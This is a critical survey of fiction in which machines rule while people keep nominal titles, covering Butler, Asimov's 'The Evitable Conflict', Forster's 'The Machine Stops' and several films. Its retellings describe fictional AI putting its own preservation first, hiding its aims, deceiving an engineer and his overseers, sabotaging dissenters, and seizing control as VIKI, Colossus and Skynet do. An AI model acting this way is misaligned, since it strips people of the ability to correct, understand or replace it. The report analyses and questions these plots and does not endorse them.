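# Fiction in which machines rule while people keep the titles

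## What kind of story is this, and where did it come from?

For more than a century, writers have imagined states in which presidents, committees and voters keep their places while machines make the decisions. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is a clear example. In 2052, four enormous computers called the Machines plan the Earth's economy, one for each region. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, visits Ching Hso-lin, who runs the Eastern Region from Shanghai. The region has 1.7 billion of the planet's 3.3 billion people. Ching explains, without embarrassment, that his job is "to a large extent" a sinecure. It gives him some social standing and gives the administration a convenient centre, but the Machine does all the work. He has no complaints. He can talk at length about strains of edible yeast, but he cannot quite remember what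 a bankrupt iodine plant makes now ("something or other. Something useful").

Nominal authority is the legal or ceremonial right to decide, regardless of who actually decides. Effective authority is the power to determine what happens, with or without a title. Ching has nominal authority over half of humanity, but the Machine in his region has effective authority. The handover is the process by which effective authority passes from people to machines, which may take anywhere from an afternoon to a century. A figurehead is a person with a title and little or no power behind it. A constitutional monarch, who signs laws that ministers wrote, is also a figurehead, but the monarch's power went to people whom voters can dismiss, while Ching's went to the Machine.

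### The boundary with stories of conquest

The gap between title and power sets these stories apart from the better-known ones in which machines take the world by force. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the President of the United States of North America gladly and irreversibly gives a computer control of the country's nuclear weapons. Colossus detects a similar machine in the Soviet Union, called Guardian, and the two begin to exchange scientific theories faster than anyone can follow. When the governments cut the connection, each computer fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to shoot down the incoming one until the leaders give in and restore the link. Colossus announces to the world that it is now in charge, and later destroys Los Angeles to punish an act of sabotage. Even if some officials keep their posts, everyone knows they no longer have power.

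The Terminator films go further and leave hardly any offices for people to hold. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the United States Congress pays for Skynet, a computer network that takes human decisions out of strategic defence. It goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. The operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet starts a nuclear war.

The boundary isn't sharp, because both of these tales open with a lawful handover of weapons, by a President in one and Congress in the other. For twenty-five days in August 1997, Skynet's America is not so different from Ching's Shanghai. But Colossus and Skynet then keep their position by killing people, and after the first missile no one can mistake the officeholders for the rulers. In a story about figureheads, people can go on making that mistake, or politely pretending to, for generations, because no single event forces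 them to notice or gives them an obvious day on which to resist.

These stories have no war to decide who rules, so most of their interest lies in whether people agreed to being ruled by machines, whether the machines mean well, and whether anyone can get out.

In this report, consent means agreement to machine rule that is informed, free and open to withdrawal. People who enjoy the results without knowing who decides have not consented, nor have people who agreed knowingly but can no longer change their minds. Benevolence means that the machines aim to serve people's good, as distinct from following their instructions. A machine might carry out a ruinous order because it is obedient, or ignore an order its owners thought sensible because it is benevolent. Escape means any way out of machine rule: leaving, switching the machines off, revolt, or the machines' own withdrawal.

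Two more terms come from people who plan for the future of AI. A scenario is a detailed account of a possible future, written to inform planning rather than to entertain. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without a seizure of power.

### Butler and the servants of the steam engine

The reasoning behind these stories predates the computer by about eighty years. According to Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), Samuel Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand, read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after it came out and began writing about it to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. His letter of 13 June 1863, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats machinery as a new kingdom of life. Butler suggests that usefulness to human beings does for machines what natural selection does for plants and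 animals, and that machines are improving far faster. He predicts that man will eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expects people to be better off as a result, because the machines will still need them for feeding and repairs and so will treat them kindly.

After making this sound almost pleasant, Butler calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. He argues that anyone who objects that this is impossible in the present state of human affairs proves that their servitude has already begun.

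Butler enlarged the letter in 1865 for a paper called the *Reasoner*, as he explains in his preface to *Erewhon*, and developed the idea fully in that novel in 1872. Its narrator finds a country that wrecked its advanced machinery about five hundred years earlier, and he translates the treatise that prompted the destruction, *The Book of the Machines*. Its unnamed author first argues that later machines could be highly conscious even though present ones have little consciousness, since molluscs have little too and much more conscious creatures came after them. He fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, rather than any machine that already exists.

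The more durable argument comes in the next chapter and does not depend on machines being conscious. The author argues that the same pressure acts on people and machines, in reply to the objection that machines must always remain man's inferiors because any machine that stops being useful dies out. People who make good use of machinery thrive, while those who neglect it or use inferior kinds lose ground to their competitors. So everyone has a reason to build better machines, and no one can stop without falling behind. In this way "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master".

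The author argues that the population has grown to a size that only machines can support. He reckons that humanity would be extinct in six weeks if it lost every machine and all knowledge of how to make one. He points to the colliers, stokers and coal merchants who already spend their lives feeding engines, and wonders whether more people now tend machines than tend other people. On this view, people who depend on machines are already serving them in a way, whether or not the machines want anything.

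One of his examples comes very close to Ching. A train driver can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but he will choose to stop only at points that other people have set for him, or when something blocks the line. The parallel is imperfect because the driver's masters are human employers. The treatise does go on to ask who drives them, but the narrator leaves out the answer as too obscure.

Butler's text also addresses each of the three questions. The treatise expects no struggle, because the change will be too slow to shock anyone and because most people "will acquiesce in any arrangement" that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. This acquiescence falls well short of consent, because nobody has asked them to agree to the arrangement, and by the time they notice it they cannot withdraw. The machines' kindness is not benevolence either, because it is like a farmer's kindness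 to livestock and lasts only as long as people are useful. The Erewhonians did escape, but with terrible losses. They destroyed all the inventions of the previous 271 years, and the civil wars are said to have killed half the population. They settled on 271 years after a long dispute over whether to spare a type of mangle used by washerwomen. The treatise had argued that waiting would only make the losses worse.

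It is hard to tell how much of this Butler believed. *Erewhon* is a satire, and he does not sound alarmed in the passage about the mangle. He also has a rival Erewhonian writer reply that machines are simply extra limbs and man a "machinate mammal". Taylor and Dorin point out that Butler had put forward this view himself in a newspaper letter of 1865. Even this writer, who defends machines, worries that an easier life will let weakness spread until the human body withers into a useless remnant. This is an early version of what writers on AI call enfeeblement, the loss of human skill and independence through reliance on machines.

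Butler doesn't describe a government run by machines either, and *Erewhon* has no minister like Ching who signs what an engine has decided. Later writers could take from it the idea that competition makes people depend on machines, and that this dependence shifts power to the machines without anyone having to seize it. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, and the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in 1951.

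### The main works

The table sets out the works that matter most to the subject.

| Year | Work | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1872 | Samuel Butler, *Erewhon* | A country has destroyed its machines for fear of becoming their servants. |
| 1909 | E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops" | People live underground in separate rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies all their needs until it breaks down. |
| 1935 | John W. Campbell, "The Machine" | A thinking machine concludes that its care is ruining the people it looks after, and leaves their planet. |
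| 1950 | Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" | Four Machines advise the officials who nominally run the world economy. |
| 1952 | Kurt Vonnegut, *Player Piano* | A computer coordinates the American economy, and only a small elite still has meaningful work. |
| 1955 | Isaac Asimov, "Franchise" | A computer questions a single citizen and works out from the answers who has won a national election. |
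| 1966 | Hannes Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer* | A history written in the future tells how computers took over the running of society from politicians. |
| 1975 | Isaac Asimov, "The Life and Times of Multivac" | A computer keeps the world peaceful and comfortable, and people who feel like its slaves shut it down. |
| 1985 | Isaac Asimov, *Robots and Empire* | Robots reason their way to a rule that places humanity as a whole above any single person. |
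| 2008 | *WALL-E* (film, Pixar) | A starship's captain has the title, while the autopilot keeps the ship from returning to Earth. |

### From engine to adviser

Ruling machines in fiction from before the 1940s are quite different from those in later fiction. Forster's is essentially a system of tubes that deliver food, medicine and music, with a "mending apparatus" that repairs the rest. Campbell's looks after the basic needs of a whole people. Machines like these have power because people cannot live without what they deliver. Butler made the same argument about the machines of the steam age.

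Then real electronic computers appeared. ENIAC, which engineers built for the United States Army, became public in 1946. It took in figures and gave back answers. Miles J. Breuer had already imagined government by machine in his 1932 story "Mechanocracy", which features a Government Machine. But ENIAC and its successors offered a believable picture of how such a machine might govern, and the fiction followed quickly. Vonnegut's economic computer is called EPICAC, a name clearly modelled on ENIAC. Asimov has Byerley describe the Machines as "the vastest conglomeration of calculating circuits ever invented". Lincoln Ngoma, Ching's counterpart in the Tropic Region, says of his office's routine, "We feed it data. We take its results. We do what it says."

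The change gave the figurehead a practical purpose. Unlike an engine, which needs stokers, a calculator needs somebody to ask the question and act on the answer, so a writer who put a calculator in charge of the world had good reason to keep the officials in their jobs. Ngoma insists his region could manage without its Machine, if a little more slowly, and Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, calls it "only a tool after all".

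It also changed the problem of escape. Anyone can turn down advice, unlike the air and food that Forster's people depend on. While trying to work out why the world economy has developed small faults, Byerley points out that the Machines cannot enforce obedience. In principle, Ching could reject tomorrow's answer and do something else. The central puzzle of Asimov's story is whether his refusal would make any difference.

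## How do Asimov's Machines rule without giving orders?

Ching could reject tomorrow's answer from the Machine, but Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist who links the stories in *I, Robot*, thinks it would make no difference if he did. Byerley invites her to his study in New York because he cannot explain the faults in the world economy. "The Evitable Conflict", published in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950, consists of their conversation and his records of visits to the four regions. It ends with her theory of how machines can govern people who are free to ignore them. The theory depends heavily on the world Asimov has described by then.

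### Four regions, four Machines

Ching is one of four Vice-Co-ordinators, who each represent a region. Ngoma's Tropic Region has 500 million people, spread over nearly half the world's land. Mackenzie's Northern Region combines North America and the former Soviet Union and still has the strongest economy. Europe has 300 million people, and its Vice-Co-ordinator, Madame Szegeczowska, calls it an economic appendage of the North and says this doesn't matter. Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, ranks above all four and is finishing his second term.

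Byerley explains the arrangement to Calvin with a theory of history. Europeans fought over which dynasty should rule the continent and which church it should follow, and later over who should own the rest of the world. Each conflict seemed inevitable, but fighting settled none of them, and they faded when conditions changed. The quarrel between capitalism and communism faded too once robots and space travel arrived, and the Machines exist to prevent the next conflict.

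The Machines have ended famine and unemployment. Byerley says it hardly matters any more who owns a factory, since any owner could run it only as the Machine directed. Nobody forces the owner to comply, but a firm that departs from the advice does worse than it might have. Butler's Erewhonian treatise describes much the same pressure.

People trust the Machines because they are robots, and robots in these stories have built-in rules. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) recounts that Asimov worked out three such rules in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, who had written "The Machine" a few years earlier. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Engineers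 build all three into the "positronic brain", an imaginary kind of computer that cannot exist without the laws.

Trust in the Machines has to rest on the Laws because nobody can inspect the Machines themselves. Vincent Silver, research director at U.S. Robots, explains that a team of mathematicians worked for several years to calculate a brain that could do similar calculations. They used it to design a more complicated brain, used that one to design another, and continued for ten steps. When Byerley asks Silver to have his staff check the result for faults, Silver says no human could. Calvin comments that perhaps roboticists should now die out, since they no longer understand their own creations.

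### A Co-ordinator who may be a robot

Byerley is an odd person to lead the inquiry, because he may be a robot himself. In "Evidence", the story before this one, he is a lawyer running for mayor, and a politician named Francis Quinn accuses him of being a robot made to look human. Calvin tells Quinn that breaking one of the Three Laws would prove Byerley human, but keeping them all would not prove him a robot, because a very good man might keep them too.

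Byerley then punches a heckler in front of a crowd and millions of viewers, which no robot could do, and he wins the election. Calvin visits him before he takes office and points out that a robot may hit a man if the man is another robot. She never gets proof. When Byerley eventually decides to die, he has his body atomised.

In the same conversation, she tells him that a robot would make the best possible ruler. It could not be cruel or corrupt, and it would step down after a decent term because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. *I Ought to be Thy Adam* (Googe, 2017) argues that the Laws would oblige Byerley, if he were a robot, to hide it. If the public found out, they would destroy him and harm themselves by losing the better candidate. The Machines, as Calvin later describes them, reason in much the same way.

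If Calvin's suspicion about Stephen Byerley is right, voters have unknowingly put a robot in the highest office on Earth. Even he is largely a figurehead, since Calvin says the Machines were already running the world by the time he became the first World Co-ordinator in 2044.

### Four explanations

The faults that trouble Byerley are small. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much, which would meet a few days of world demand at most. The Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule. The mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have produced too little since the spring. The hydroponics plant at Tientsin, which grows yeast for food, has shut several vats and laid off a few thousand workers.

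In the Eastern Region, waste came to about a thousandth of one per cent of output in the Machine's first years. It is now just under a tenth of one per cent, nearly a hundred times as much but still very little. Ching attributes the rise to growth, since the region's yeast industry is twenty times larger than before the Machine. But Silver has told Byerley that errors cannot happen at all, and Byerley fears that even small ones may be the first step towards a final war.

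Byerley first considers whether the Machines are faulty. Silver says that they correct themselves and that an error in their circuits would violate the laws of nature. Byerley then secretly gives one of them its own decision about steel and the actual outcome, and asks it to explain the difference. It answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Next he suspects false data. Mackenzie, who knows more robotics than the other Vice-Co-ordinators, says that the Machines check every new figure against all the data they already hold. If someone reported an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa, the Machine would refuse to give an answer. To deceive it, someone would need a whole set of consistent figures whose errors were too subtle for it to detect, and Mackenzie thinks no human could produce one.

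Byerley concludes the Machines' answers must be right and people are ignoring them. Szegeczowska has already wondered aloud whether the company that runs Almaden consulted its Machine. Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a small, mainly Northern association that wants to be rid of the Machines. Its members run factories and farming combines, and they hate being what they call "the Machine's office-boy". Byerley thinks they are disobeying on purpose, so that the public will lose faith in the Machines and abandon them. He plans to outlaw the Society and make every executive and engineer swear they do not belong to it. He admits this will restrict some civil liberties.

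Calvin tells him it won't work, and offers a fourth explanation: the Machines intend the errors.

Byerley's process of elimination is less thorough than it looks because he never properly deals with missing data, though two of his hosts bring it up. Mackenzie describes cotton buyers who grade a bale by feeling a tuft, listening to it and touching it with their tongues. No chemist knows exactly what they are testing, so nobody can give the Machine the measurements. Ngoma remembers a labour shortage in Mexico caused by a lack of women nearby. No one had thought to give the Machine data about sex. A Machine could therefore work perfectly, with only correct figures, and still miscalculate how many workers will come to dig a canal. Silver considers this possibility only for the steel question, where he calls it unlikely.

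### Why disobedience fails

Calvin objects to Byerley's theory because she thinks nobody can thwart the Machines by disobeying them. When an executive departs from a Machine's advice, the Machine adds the departure to its data for the next problem. It learns how far that person tends to stray, and in which direction, then biases its next answer just enough that disobeying it produces the right result.

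Asimov gives no figures, but suppose a region needs 100 tons of copper and its manager always delivers 10 per cent less than the Machine advises. Advice of 100 would produce only 90, so the Machine divides 100 by 0.9, the fraction the manager delivers, and advises 111. The manager cuts that by a tenth, and the region gets its 100 tons. If a manager always falls short by a fraction *d*, the right advice is the target divided by 1 − *d*. For a manager who always overshoots by a quarter, the Machine divides by 1.25 and advises 80.

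This works only as long as the manager starts from the advice and keeps adjusting it in the same way, and it fails if the manager learns about the correction. Suppose the manager works out that the real target behind the 111 is 100, still wants to come in a tenth below it, and so delivers 90 tons. The Machine's records show a cut of 19 per cent, so it advises 123 next time. The manager works out the correction again and delivers another 90, and the advice rises to 137. Output no longer depends on the advice, so no figure the Machine could give would bring in 100 tons.

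Erratic people are also hard for the Machine to allow for. A manager who tosses a coin each month to decide whether to deliver 10 tons too many or 10 too few will deliver the right amount on average, but will be off by 10 tons every month. The Machine can't allow for a first offence either, because it has no record to work from.

The Machines therefore need secrecy for a practical reason as well as the kinder one Calvin gives later. An obedient manager and a disobedient one would receive different figures for the same job, and they could discover this by comparing them. The correction is also likely to work worst on people who distrust the Machines and study what they do, such as members of the Society for Humanity. Removing these people from their posts would be more reliable than correcting for them.

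### How opponents lose their posts

Calvin believes the Machines are causing the shortfalls deliberately. If they can compensate for disobedience, she reasons, then disobedience cannot be the cause, and she also accepts that they make no mistakes. She describes them as rocking the boat very slightly, just enough to shake off the few people who endanger it. The table compares the story's main cases.

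| What went wrong | Who lost by it | Link to the Society for Humanity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Steel produced 20,000 long tons too much | The company's directors | Five of them are members | Calvin says they are losing their grip on the industry, "or will" |
| The Mexican Canal fell two months behind | Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge | Member | Resigned, then refused the offer of a lower post |
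| The Almaden mines produced too little mercury | Consolidated Cinnabar, a Northern company | At least one of the men concerned is a member | Selling out to a Spanish group |
| An iodine plant went bankrupt | Rama Vrasayana, who ran it | Member | Became an engineer at the rival plant, on lower pay |
| Yeast vats at Tientsin stood idle | A few thousand workers | None mentioned | Temporarily out of work, or moved to other jobs |

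None of these removals needed an order. The Machine let a competitor with a better process open in the same city as Vrasayana, and did not warn him to modernise or merge. Ching finds the missing warning surprising but doesn't pursue it. At Almaden, poor results have caused unrest in the Spanish province, and Szegeczowska trusts the new Spanish owners to follow the Machine. Creditors, buyers and employers remove people for ordinary business reasons. Byerley's ban would have needed an act of Congress, and the people it affected would at least have known what they were accused of.

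The First Law would seem to protect Vrasayana, who has come to some harm. Calvin replies that the Machines work for all humanity rather than any single person, so for them the Law forbids harming humanity or letting it come to harm. (Asimov's later novels turn this into a separate rule, the Zeroth Law.) She then gets Byerley to agree that economic dislocation harms humanity most, and that destroying the Machines would be the most likely way to cause it. The Machines must therefore put their own preservation first.

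Self-preservation, which came last in the original Laws, now comes first, and obedience has more or less disappeared. Sims points out in *Of the People, for the People, by the Robots* that even the original Laws let a robot overrule its creators or its voters, because preventing harm ranks above following orders. A robot charged with preventing harm to humanity in general could find grounds to refuse almost anything.

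Calvin's widening of the Law doesn't really follow from her premise. A doctor may work for a whole town without gaining the right to injure one of the patients. The Machines ruin careers without any sign of strain, but in "Evidence" Calvin treated harming one person to protect others as much graver. She said that a robot that had to kill a madman to save a houseful of people would need psychotherapy, and might go mad from breaking the First Law in order to keep it.

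Calvin says a Machine may harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number. But the Machine itself estimates the harm on each side. Clarke notes that harm to a group is far harder to estimate than harm to an individual, so Calvin's limit is weakest in the cases where she needs it.

### What happened to Villafranca

Villafranca's case is the most disturbing. Part of his canal caved in, though Ngoma recalls no deaths. When his superiors ran his data through the Machine again, it gave different figures from those he had used, and they decided he had failed to allow for heavy rain. Villafranca protested that the Machine's answer had been different the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. Ngoma dismisses this because he would expect Villafranca to deny blame.

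If Calvin is right, Villafranca was very probably telling the truth. The Machine would have given him figures that would bring down the cutting, and later given his employers the correct ones, so that he was blamed. This is much more serious than shading a production target, because the Machine would have deceived both an honest engineer and the people judging him, and risked the lives of the workers in the cutting. Villafranca's offence would have been belonging to an association whose annual conference he attended, not disobeying the Machine. His superiors could not clear him, because they settled the dispute by asking the Machine.

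Calvin passes over all this and says only that he is no longer in charge of an important project. She is more interested in the Machine's reply about steel. She argues that it refused to *admit* an explanation, which is different from saying that there was none or that it could not find one. The Machines must not make people unhappy, and knowing that the Machines were directing their future might make people unhappy and hurt their pride.

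Robots do behave like this elsewhere in *I, Robot*. Clarke cites a mind-reading robot that gives people the answers they want to hear, because it counts hurt feelings as harm. Even so, Calvin is resting a lot on one word. In ordinary English, a matter that "admits of no explanation" simply has none. (Earlier in the evening, Byerley tells her that he has never heard her make a pun before.)

Susan Calvin's theory also makes it strange that the Machines let her repeat it. Five years later she tells the whole story to a reporter whose news service has a potential audience of three billion. If this knowledge harms humanity, the Machines should have kept her from spreading it.

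### How good is the guess?

Byerley objects that Calvin can't be sure of any of this. She agrees that it is a guess, but one "based on a lifetime's experience with robots". At the start of the evening she had told him that this experience was nearly useless here, because the Machines are too specialised to have personalities and leave little room for the Laws to interact. When she later talks to the reporter, she calls her conclusion "all the truth".

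It is hard to imagine what could prove Calvin wrong. She can explain a region's prosperity as its Machine steering well, and a Society member's failure as the Machine steering against an enemy. If a loyal manager obeyed the Machine and failed, she could still say that it had reasons too complex for people to follow.

The fault at Tientsin should trouble Susan Calvin more than it does. It is one of the four Byerley started with, and it put a few thousand people out of work, but neither he nor Calvin connects it with a member of the Society for Humanity. Ching's explanation, which needs no plot, is that demand for different yeasts is hard to predict because tastes keep changing.

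The pattern among the other cases is suggestive, but Byerley found it by starting from failures and looking for members. The Society recruits among the heads of large companies, so he was likely to find some. If one senior manager in ten belonged, a board of ten would include at least one member about two times in three, whether the company was doing well or badly. Finding five members among World Steel's directors is more striking, though Asimov doesn't give the size of the board. To test the pattern, Byerley would also need to count the members whose firms are thriving and the failures with no member nearby.

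Byerley could also submit the same problem twice, once in the name of a Society member and once in the name of a loyal official, and compare the answers. Villafranca's complaint describes something close to this experiment, but nobody looks for a record of the first answer. Calvin makes one prediction, that Byerley will run into trouble at every turn if he tries to outlaw the Society. The story ends before he can try, and a purge of powerful industrialists would probably run into trouble even if the Machines did nothing.

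Clarke instead thinks the Machines are practising "artificial stupidity", making mistakes on purpose so that people will believe machines are fallible and humans still have a part to play. This fits Ngoma and Mackenzie, who take comfort from the Machines' limits, and could explain Tientsin as well. However, nobody in the story suggests it, and it doesn't explain why the losses fall on the Society in particular. A retelling in Deseret News (2026) keeps Calvin's version, in which the Machines give bad instructions to weaken their opponents. Asimov probably meant readers to accept that version, since Calvin is his expert and Byerley runs out of objections, but the evidence he gives her is weak.

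### "It never had any, really"

Byerley concludes from Calvin's theory that the Society for Humanity is right and mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies, "It never had any, really." People were always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war, and economic and social forces they did not understand. The Machines do understand these forces, so on her account they protect people from accidents without taking anything from them.

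She has a point about most individual lives. Ching's great-grandfather died in the Japanese invasion of China, and his grandfather lived through the civil war. Asimov remarks that nobody but their children knew or cared. It would be hard to argue that either man had a say in the future that his descendants later lost.

Her comparison fails in other ways. The Machines react to opposition, whereas a drought does not arrange for a farmer who digs a well to lose the land. Calvin herself says almost immediately that no one can stop the Machines, because they will deal with anyone who tries as they are dealing with the Society. People could also study the old forces and sometimes overcome them. Ngoma boasts that his region has wiped out the tsetse fly and the mosquito that carries malaria. In Byerley's account of history, colonised peoples decided to govern themselves and so ended a dispute that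 no war between the empires had settled. Earlier generations often did not understand the forces that moved them, but nothing was deliberately hiding the explanation from them, as the Machines do.

More is also at stake than a few lost jobs. Calvin says that no one knows what the ultimate good of humanity will require. It might be a farming or herding civilisation with fewer people, complete urbanisation, a rigid caste society, or anarchy. She says the Machines will take people there, preferably without telling them, since people would resist. She does not explain how the Machines would reduce the population. Her claim that humanity never controlled its future is no reason to let something else choose that future. If the Machines chose badly, the secrecy would make it very hard for anyone to find out.

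Sims thinks that Asimov sides with the Machines and plays down people's fear of being ruled by something alien to them. Asimov's later remarks give this some support. He said in *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov*, held in 1976 and edited by Ingersoll (1987), that machines intelligent enough to replace human beings ought to do so, and that the sooner it happened, the better for other forms of life. But he also warned there that the point of a story is not always what its author believes. In the story, Byerley calls the prospect of rule by the Machines horrible, and Calvin has the last word, answering that perhaps it is wonderful, before the fire in his study goes out.

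### The coup in the 2004 film

Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004) keeps the widened First Law, but its machine controls people openly instead of steering them quietly. VIKI, the film's counterpart to the Machines, is the central computer of U.S. Robotics in the Chicago of 2035. It has concluded from wars and pollution that people cannot be trusted with their own survival. It reasons that, to protect humanity, some humans must die and the rest must give up some of their freedom. Calvin could have made most of this argument, but VIKI enforces it through a new model of household robot that has just gone on sale across the country. One night these robots order people indoors, impose a curfew and attack anyone who resists.

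Googe contrasts the two versions and describes the film's robot, VIKI, as enslaving humanity for the good of individual humans, which the widened Law is supposed to prevent. But the widened Law seems to be what drives VIKI, since its robots hurt individuals for the sake of humanity. The rule that lets a Machine withhold a warning from an iodine plant can also justify a curfew. Asimov's Machines don't need a curfew, because they already control the economy and hardly anyone has noticed.

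VIKI explains its reasoning to Del Spooner, the detective on the case, which Asimov's Machine refused to do for Byerley. Spooner therefore knows what he is fighting and where to find it, and he destroys VIKI by injecting microscopic machines into its brain. Vrasayana has no such target. He lost his plant to a competitor with a better process and now works for that competitor.

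## How do the people in "The Machine Stops" lose control of what they built?

The people in Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) lose control of the Machine without anyone taking it from them. They live inside this worldwide system, which their ancestors designed, and still describe it as their tool. By the time it begins to fail, no one alive knows how to mend it.

The people first lose the ability to change what the Machine does, which hardly anyone notices because everything still works. Much later they lose the ability to keep it running, and they die when it breaks down.

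### Life in the cells

Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, lives underground in a six-sided room with an armchair and a reading-desk. She is about five feet tall and has no teeth or hair. Buttons bring her food, clothes, music, literature and a hot bath. When she feels ill, a medical apparatus drops from the ceiling and treats her in her chair.

Vashti knows several thousand people and talks to them remotely from her room. If she switches off her line for three minutes, bells are ringing all over the room when she switches it back on. She gives ten-minute lectures from her chair to people listening in their own rooms. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the world and appears to her on a round blue plate. The plate doesn't show fine changes of expression, so she can't be sure whether he is sad, but she thinks the picture is good enough for practical purposes.

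Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, points out that this society has ended hunger and war and made people materially equal, and that some readers would enjoy Vashti's days. But she decides very little about her own life. A mother's duties end when her child is born, and public nurseries take over. Men travel across the world to father children where the population needs them. Babies who look likely to grow up strong are killed at their first examination, on the theory that an athlete would be unhappy in a cell. Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after a lecture goes badly, but she has so far been refused because deaths may not outnumber births.

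### Committees, permits and the Book

Officially, people are in charge. The Central Committee, the highest authority, publishes the Book of the Machine, which lists the right button for every contingency. Vashti keeps a copy by her bed. Below the Central Committee, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus is responsible for repairs. Anyone who wants to visit the surface needs a respirator and an Egression-permit. The worst penalty is Homelessness, expulsion to the surface without a respirator, which everyone understands to be a death sentence.

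Readers never meet a member of either committee and see only the committees' replies and announcements. The committees still have some real authority over individuals, since the Committee can refuse Kuno permission to become a father and threaten him with death.

Earlier committees may have had more control. When pilots were dying in races to keep up with the sun around the globe, the Committee of the Machine, then "rising into prominence", made the races illegal. Later generations also remember a Great Rebellion, and the bones of the people expelled after it still lie around the exits. Forster says almost nothing else about the rebellion, but it means that the handover was not entirely peaceful, even though people are docile by Vashti's time.

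### Kuno finds his own way out

Kuno could have applied for a permit to visit the surface, but he wants to find his own way there, and this shocks Vashti much more than the destination does. He starts by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room to recover a sense of near and far. Then it occurs to him that the workmen who built the city must have needed ventilation shafts, and he finds one behind the tiles of the topmost tunnel. He trains for the climb until he can hold his pillow at arm's length for several minutes. Near the top, he jumps in the dark for a handle he only hopes is there.

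The handle turns, and the stopper that seals the shaft blows out of the ground with Kuno clinging to it. He lands in a grassy hollow in Wessex, bleeding from the nose and ears. The outer air hurts him, but artificial air pours from the shaft and collects in the hollow, and he survives by ducking down to breathe it. At dusk he climbs high enough to see some low, colourless hills, which he loves.

Then the flow of air stops, because the Mending Apparatus has closed the gap in the tunnel. The Apparatus's long white worms come up the shaft, wind themselves round him and drag him down. A woman who lives on the surface hears him calling and tries to help, but one of the worms pierces her throat and kills her.

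When Vashti visits him, Kuno tells her that people made the Machine to do their will, but "we cannot make it do our will now". At this point the music is still in tune and the air is fresh. Kuno is complaining that the Machine keeps developing in directions no person chose, rather than predicting a breakdown.

Vashti thinks Kuno is mad. She asks whether any air-ship has detected people on the surface, or whether any lecturer has dealt with them, and he admits that none has. But her society has almost stopped looking, so air-ship passengers could miss a survivor in plain view. On her own flight, the passengers objected to the starlight until the attendant pulled down the blinds. Vashti asked the attendant to cover the window over the Himalayas, then shut out the Caucasus and Greece herself, because they gave her no ideas.

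### Nobody understands the whole

In Forster's story, the "master brains" who designed the Machine died and left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion of them. Every year people served the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The better they knew their own duties, the less they understood their neighbours', until no one in the world understood the whole Machine.

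It might seem that nothing has been lost, since the directions survive and somebody knows each part of them. But directions cover only what their writers foresaw. As Vashti boards the air-ship, a man in front of her drops his copy of the Book. In the cells, the floor would lift it back to him, but the gangway has no such mechanism. The passengers stop. The man feels his arm muscles to see how they have failed him, someone remarks that they will be late, and they all walk on, Vashti stepping on the pages. A book on the floor has defeated a whole party of educated people. (Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, later used the story to illustrate enfeeblement.)

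The people in "The Machine Stops" can no longer change how the Machine runs their lives because nobody still has the job of understanding how its parts fit together. Specialisation alone doesn't explain this. No single worker in a shipyard of 1909 could have built an ocean liner, but the shipyard employed designers who understood the whole ship and could change the plan. Vashti would like a smaller bed, but beds are the same size all over the world, and a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine. Air-ships fly almost empty because keeping the service going is easier than cutting it back. Such arrangements continue without anyone having to decide that they should.

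Efficiency also hides the workers' lack of understanding. Workers who carefully follow good directions will get good results whether or not they understand them. Their lack of understanding shows only when something happens that the directions don't cover, which may take a very long time in a sealed and uniform world.

Forster blames this kind of dependence on people's desire for comfort, whereas Butler's treatise blamed competition. Forster's story is gloomier in one respect, because its world has a single Machine and no rivals, so a worldwide agreement to stop competing would not help.

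### Two changes that nobody ordered

The first of two large changes in the years after Kuno's adventure is the abolition of respirators. Advanced thinkers have long considered trips to the surface vulgar. The change is "accepted quietly" except by a few lecturers, who complain that they can no longer visit their subject. They then find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from earlier lectures. One celebrated speaker warns his audience against first-hand ideas and recommends studying the French Revolution through a chain of ten intermediaries.

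Abolishing respirators does more damage than it first seems to, because it removes the last lawful way to check the Book's account of the outside world. It also removes the only equipment that might have let people leave when the air went bad, and in the final panic some of them scream for respirators.

The second change is the return of religion. Vashti used to be half ashamed of kissing the Book and would first glance around her empty room. Now people like her begin to talk openly about the peace they feel when they handle it or press a button. The Book gains a page of praise, then a complicated ritual. Everyone avoids the word "religion", and in theory the Machine is still "the creation and the implement of man". But anyone who rejects the minimum creed, "undenominational Mechanism", risks Homelessness. People still own the Machine in name, but they pray to it, so in a sense all humanity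 has become a figurehead.

Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, writes that the Machine bans respirators and restores worship to combat rebels like Kuno. According to Forster's narrator, however, the Central Committee announced both changes but no more caused them than the kings of the imperialistic period caused war. The Committee gave way to "some invincible pressure, which came no one knew whither", and once it had satisfied that pressure, another took its place.

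This makes the Central Committee an unusual figurehead because, unlike Ching, it has no decision-maker behind it. If Kuno had overthrown its members and replaced them with his friends, they would have taken over the job of making announcements and found no hidden ruler to depose.

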